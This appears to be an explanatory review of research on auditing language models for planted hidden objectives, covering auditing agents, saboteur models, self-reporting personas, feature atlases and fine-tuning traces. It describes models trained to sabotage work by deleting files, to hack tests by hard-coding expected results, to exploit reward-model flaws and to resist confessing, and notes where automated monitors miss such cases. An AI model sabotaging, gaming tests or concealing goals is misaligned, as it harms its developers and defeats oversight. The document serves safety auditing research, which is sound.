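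In one case, the agent found the bias toward Anthropic by using the tool that has the model write the user's next message. The model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent posed as employees of different AI companies and noticed that the model treated them differently. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 games, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, but it rarely succeeded with chat alone.

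Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised wins from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised them to 14 in 16. But text completion with a helper raised them to 15 in 16 without access to activations.

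### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent, by asking a language model to judge whether a tool's output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that scored well often failed to help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools. In two thirds of the games where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled the agent. For example, steering models toward honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those faults.

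An agent can also have the evidence and fail to recognize what it means. One model had learned to write the expected test results into programs that were supposed to solve impossible problems. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, although the feature is an obvious clue to anyone who already knows the answer. A tool's score alone therefore overstates its usefulness if the person or program reading its output has to think of the right hypothesis first.

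### Telling planted models from clean ones

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so an auditor never has to conclude that a model is clean. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built an auditing game with two clean versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three that they trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files that programmers need for testing. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

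An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to classify the five models as saboteurs or clean. The researcher got all five right, with more than 97% confidence that the saboteurs were trying to do harm and less than 50% for each clean model. Guessing at random for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

The automated tester's own report and scores identified only one saboteur. For the other two, it had usually flagged the damning conversations individually, but they did not show up in the summary. For example, if 10 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 3, those 10 raise the overall average by only 0.035. The human researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

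The game was harder than it might have been because the clean models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. With better-behaved clean models, the averages alone would have been enough to identify all the saboteurs. But the saboteurs were also easier to catch than the researchers had intended, because they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

### Training a second persona to report on the first

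In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report on itself. They added a small set of extra weights that an engineer can switch on after the model has answered. With these weights on, the model writes a review of its answer and ends with "pass" or "fail". The weights are off while the model answers users, so training them can't change its normal behaviour.

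The training examples have to teach the model to report what it knows rather than what an outsider could see. To make them, the researchers gave a model the same task with and without a hidden instruction, such as a request to be kind when reviewing someone's essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions and wrote a first-person review of the answer, as though it had known the reason for the bias.

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on an open copy of the model that exploits a reward model's fictional flaws. Half of the test answers exploited one of these flaws.

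| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| the model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| the model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reported accuracy of 96% is the average of the last row. It didn't depend on training examples about reward hacking, since a version trained only on seven other topics, such as jailbreaks and unethical instructions, did equally well.

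The researchers argue that the second persona must be drawing on hidden knowledge, because outsiders can't see the fictional flaws in the answers. The result for ordinary Llama weakens this argument. It had no information about the flaws but flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers and only 1.7% of the clean ones, which means that many of the exploiting answers must have looked odd. The written reviews are better evidence, because they often named the specific flaw and some cited a fictional Oxford study from the model's training. When the researchers switched on the extra weights in an empty conversation, the model often listed the flaws it had learned to exploit.

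The 96% figure also depends on half of the answers being bad. If only 1% of a model's answers exploited a flaw, the method would catch nearly all of them but also flag 4.7% of the clean ones, so only about one flagged answer in six would be a real case. The researchers trained each version once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review. A variant that needs less compute, because the extra weights stay off while the model rereads its answer, was 85% to 87% accurate.

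The method did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless the training examples included some. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent a statistic as false when making it up. If so, the method may also fail to detect a goal that shapes a model's answers but that the model does not represent as a goal.

### Looking for what other models lack

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model gives an auditor thousands of features, most of which are ordinary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove the ordinary ones first. They train one dictionary of features, the atlas, on four language models together. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and try to predict the fifth model's activations from the atlas features that are active in the other four. They then train a small sparse autoencoder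 on whatever this prediction misses:

residual = the model's actual activations − the activations predicted from the atlas

In the mixed mouse network, for example, a cheese two rows up and two columns to the right gives activations of 4 and 6. If other networks also represent the cheese in that position, the atlas predicts (4, 6). If the audited network's activations are actually (4, 7), the residual is (0, 1), which must come from something that the other networks don't represent in the same way.

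Wu and Che used small sets of extra weights to plant three harmless objectives in Mistral and Qwen, two open models. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's view that the planets move on epicycles, and to advocate the worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. On average, the features for these objectives were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on relevant prompts as on controls.

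The method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six test runs. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary trained on a pair of models. When the researchers suppressed the six strongest residual directions, the models stopped pursuing the objectives.

These results are good for finding the mechanism behind a known behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the method could discover an unknown objective, because Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing conversations that showed the objective with conversations that did not. An auditor who had those conversations could discover the interest in Lunaria Mousse by reading them. The atlas also treats anything all the reference models share as normal, so it would miss a goal they had all acquired.

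Wu and Che found one tendency that nobody had planted. Compared with four models from other developers, Qwen had distinctive features for emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. In one set of test prompts, it justified every answer in terms of law and order, and suppressing those features cut the share to 42%. The researchers had chosen to look at political topics, and they have no answer key to show whether they missed anything.

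### The traces that planting leaves

An objective may be easy to find because the researchers planted it clumsily. They often use narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training leaves traces in the model's activations even when the model processes text unrelated to that subject.

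They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after its fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations to exaggerate their effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model with the differences added wrote about a "cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". It had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats.

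An auditing agent given these results identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. The first agent still did so for 82% when it could not send the model prompts of its own.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them better by favoring cake-related words whatever the context. When they removed this constant difference, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the difference came from overfitting.

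Ordinary training on many kinds of conversation left few or no readable traces. Narrow fine-tuning was also detectable when the researchers compared the finished model with a version from before chat training. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference between the models now included everything learned about being an assistant. A method that succeeds because narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces may fail on a model with ordinary training.

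### One behaviour planted in many ways

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, even at one unrelated sample for every ten relevant ones, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy unreliable. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour much harder to find in two, much easier in two and about equally hard in four.

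To test how much an audit's result depends on how a model was made, researchers used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours in small models. One group of models believed false facts about baking, another preferred Italian food, and a third brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. The researchers adjusted the training so that, for each behaviour, nearly all the models showed it about equally often. Otherwise, one method's models might have seemed harder to audit only because the planted behaviour was weaker.

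In the most realistic method, they rebuilt a stage of the model's original training and changed some of its data to favour the behaviour. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. They also made copies, in which a second model learned the behaviour from the first model's answers. These are the average success rates of an activation oracle:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour found |
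|---|---|
| any of the direct methods | 41.1% |
| changes to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| copying another model | 16.3% |
| copying a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |

The copies may be harder to interpret because they were never trained on the unnatural text that planted the behaviour in the first model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are probably not due to chance. But the ranking of the methods often changed with the behaviour, the tool or the base model. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool would work on a model made in another way.

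### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded a bare "yes" or "no", and when someone asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reason, which an auditor could mistake for concealment.

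Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should still resemble the model it came from in its knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. They measured this for 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues. A version of the logit lens tended to recover behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Making a model more realistic can therefore make it easier to interpret, so tests on model organisms may not always exaggerate what the tools can do.

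But the relationship was not consistent. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. Among models with a racial bias, the activations revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but among models with a gender bias, they revealed less in those that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the damage causes the differences.

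They recommend training on pairs of answers instead of on examples to copy, because this preserved more of the model's medical knowledge. They also recommend moving the finished weights part of the way back toward the original ones:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × finished weight

If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, q = 0.8 gives 0.58. In a model biased by patients' ages, q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while the rest of the model recovered. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak for the test.

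They advise against mixing in conversation data, which made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing, but the medical models had almost no readable traces for it to remove.

### Whether a goal learned from reward would look the same

Designers of these games mostly accept that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, but points out that knowing the planted behaviour lets researchers measure what an audit misses. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best imitates future models, so researchers should test their tools on models made in many ways. Szablewski and colleagues agree, and would add copied models to the tests because these models are easy to make and hard to interpret.

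Anthropic has also used its agents to audit real models. One agent noticed that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. The agents can therefore find tendencies nobody planted, but such discoveries don't show what share of these tendencies the agents catch.

None of the studies that compared ways of planting a behaviour included a behaviour acquired through reinforcement learning. Szablewski and colleagues say such a behaviour might leave quite different signs. They also expect behaviours acquired earlier in training to be harder to detect, because these become more entangled with everything else the model learns.

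Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task has no single subject, such as cakes, so it may not leave the constant trace that Minder and colleagues found. But the tasks may have other things in common. In the small mathematics model that Du and colleagues studied, for example, training mainly strengthened features for the layout that every task rewarded. Every task also has a grader, so a model that had come to seek reward might carry a readable trace of grading in every context. Researchers could look for such a trace by comparing checkpoints from a long training run.

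A model might also be unable to describe a goal that it learned from reward. In AuditBench, before any training against confessing, models trained on descriptions of their behaviour were more than five times as likely to confess to it as models trained only to perform it. The second group did sometimes confess, which suggests that practice can give a model some knowledge of its own habits. But the method of Dietz and colleagues, which relies on self-reports, has had its most impressive success on a model whose training included descriptions of its intended goal.

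Scoring an audit would also be harder without a planted objective. In most of these tests, a judge compares the auditor's answer with a short description of what the researchers planted. The judge would have no such description for the maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues, which tended to move toward both the cheese and the top right corner. If an auditor reported that the agent's goal was to reach the cheese, the judge would have to decide whether that counts as finding its goal.
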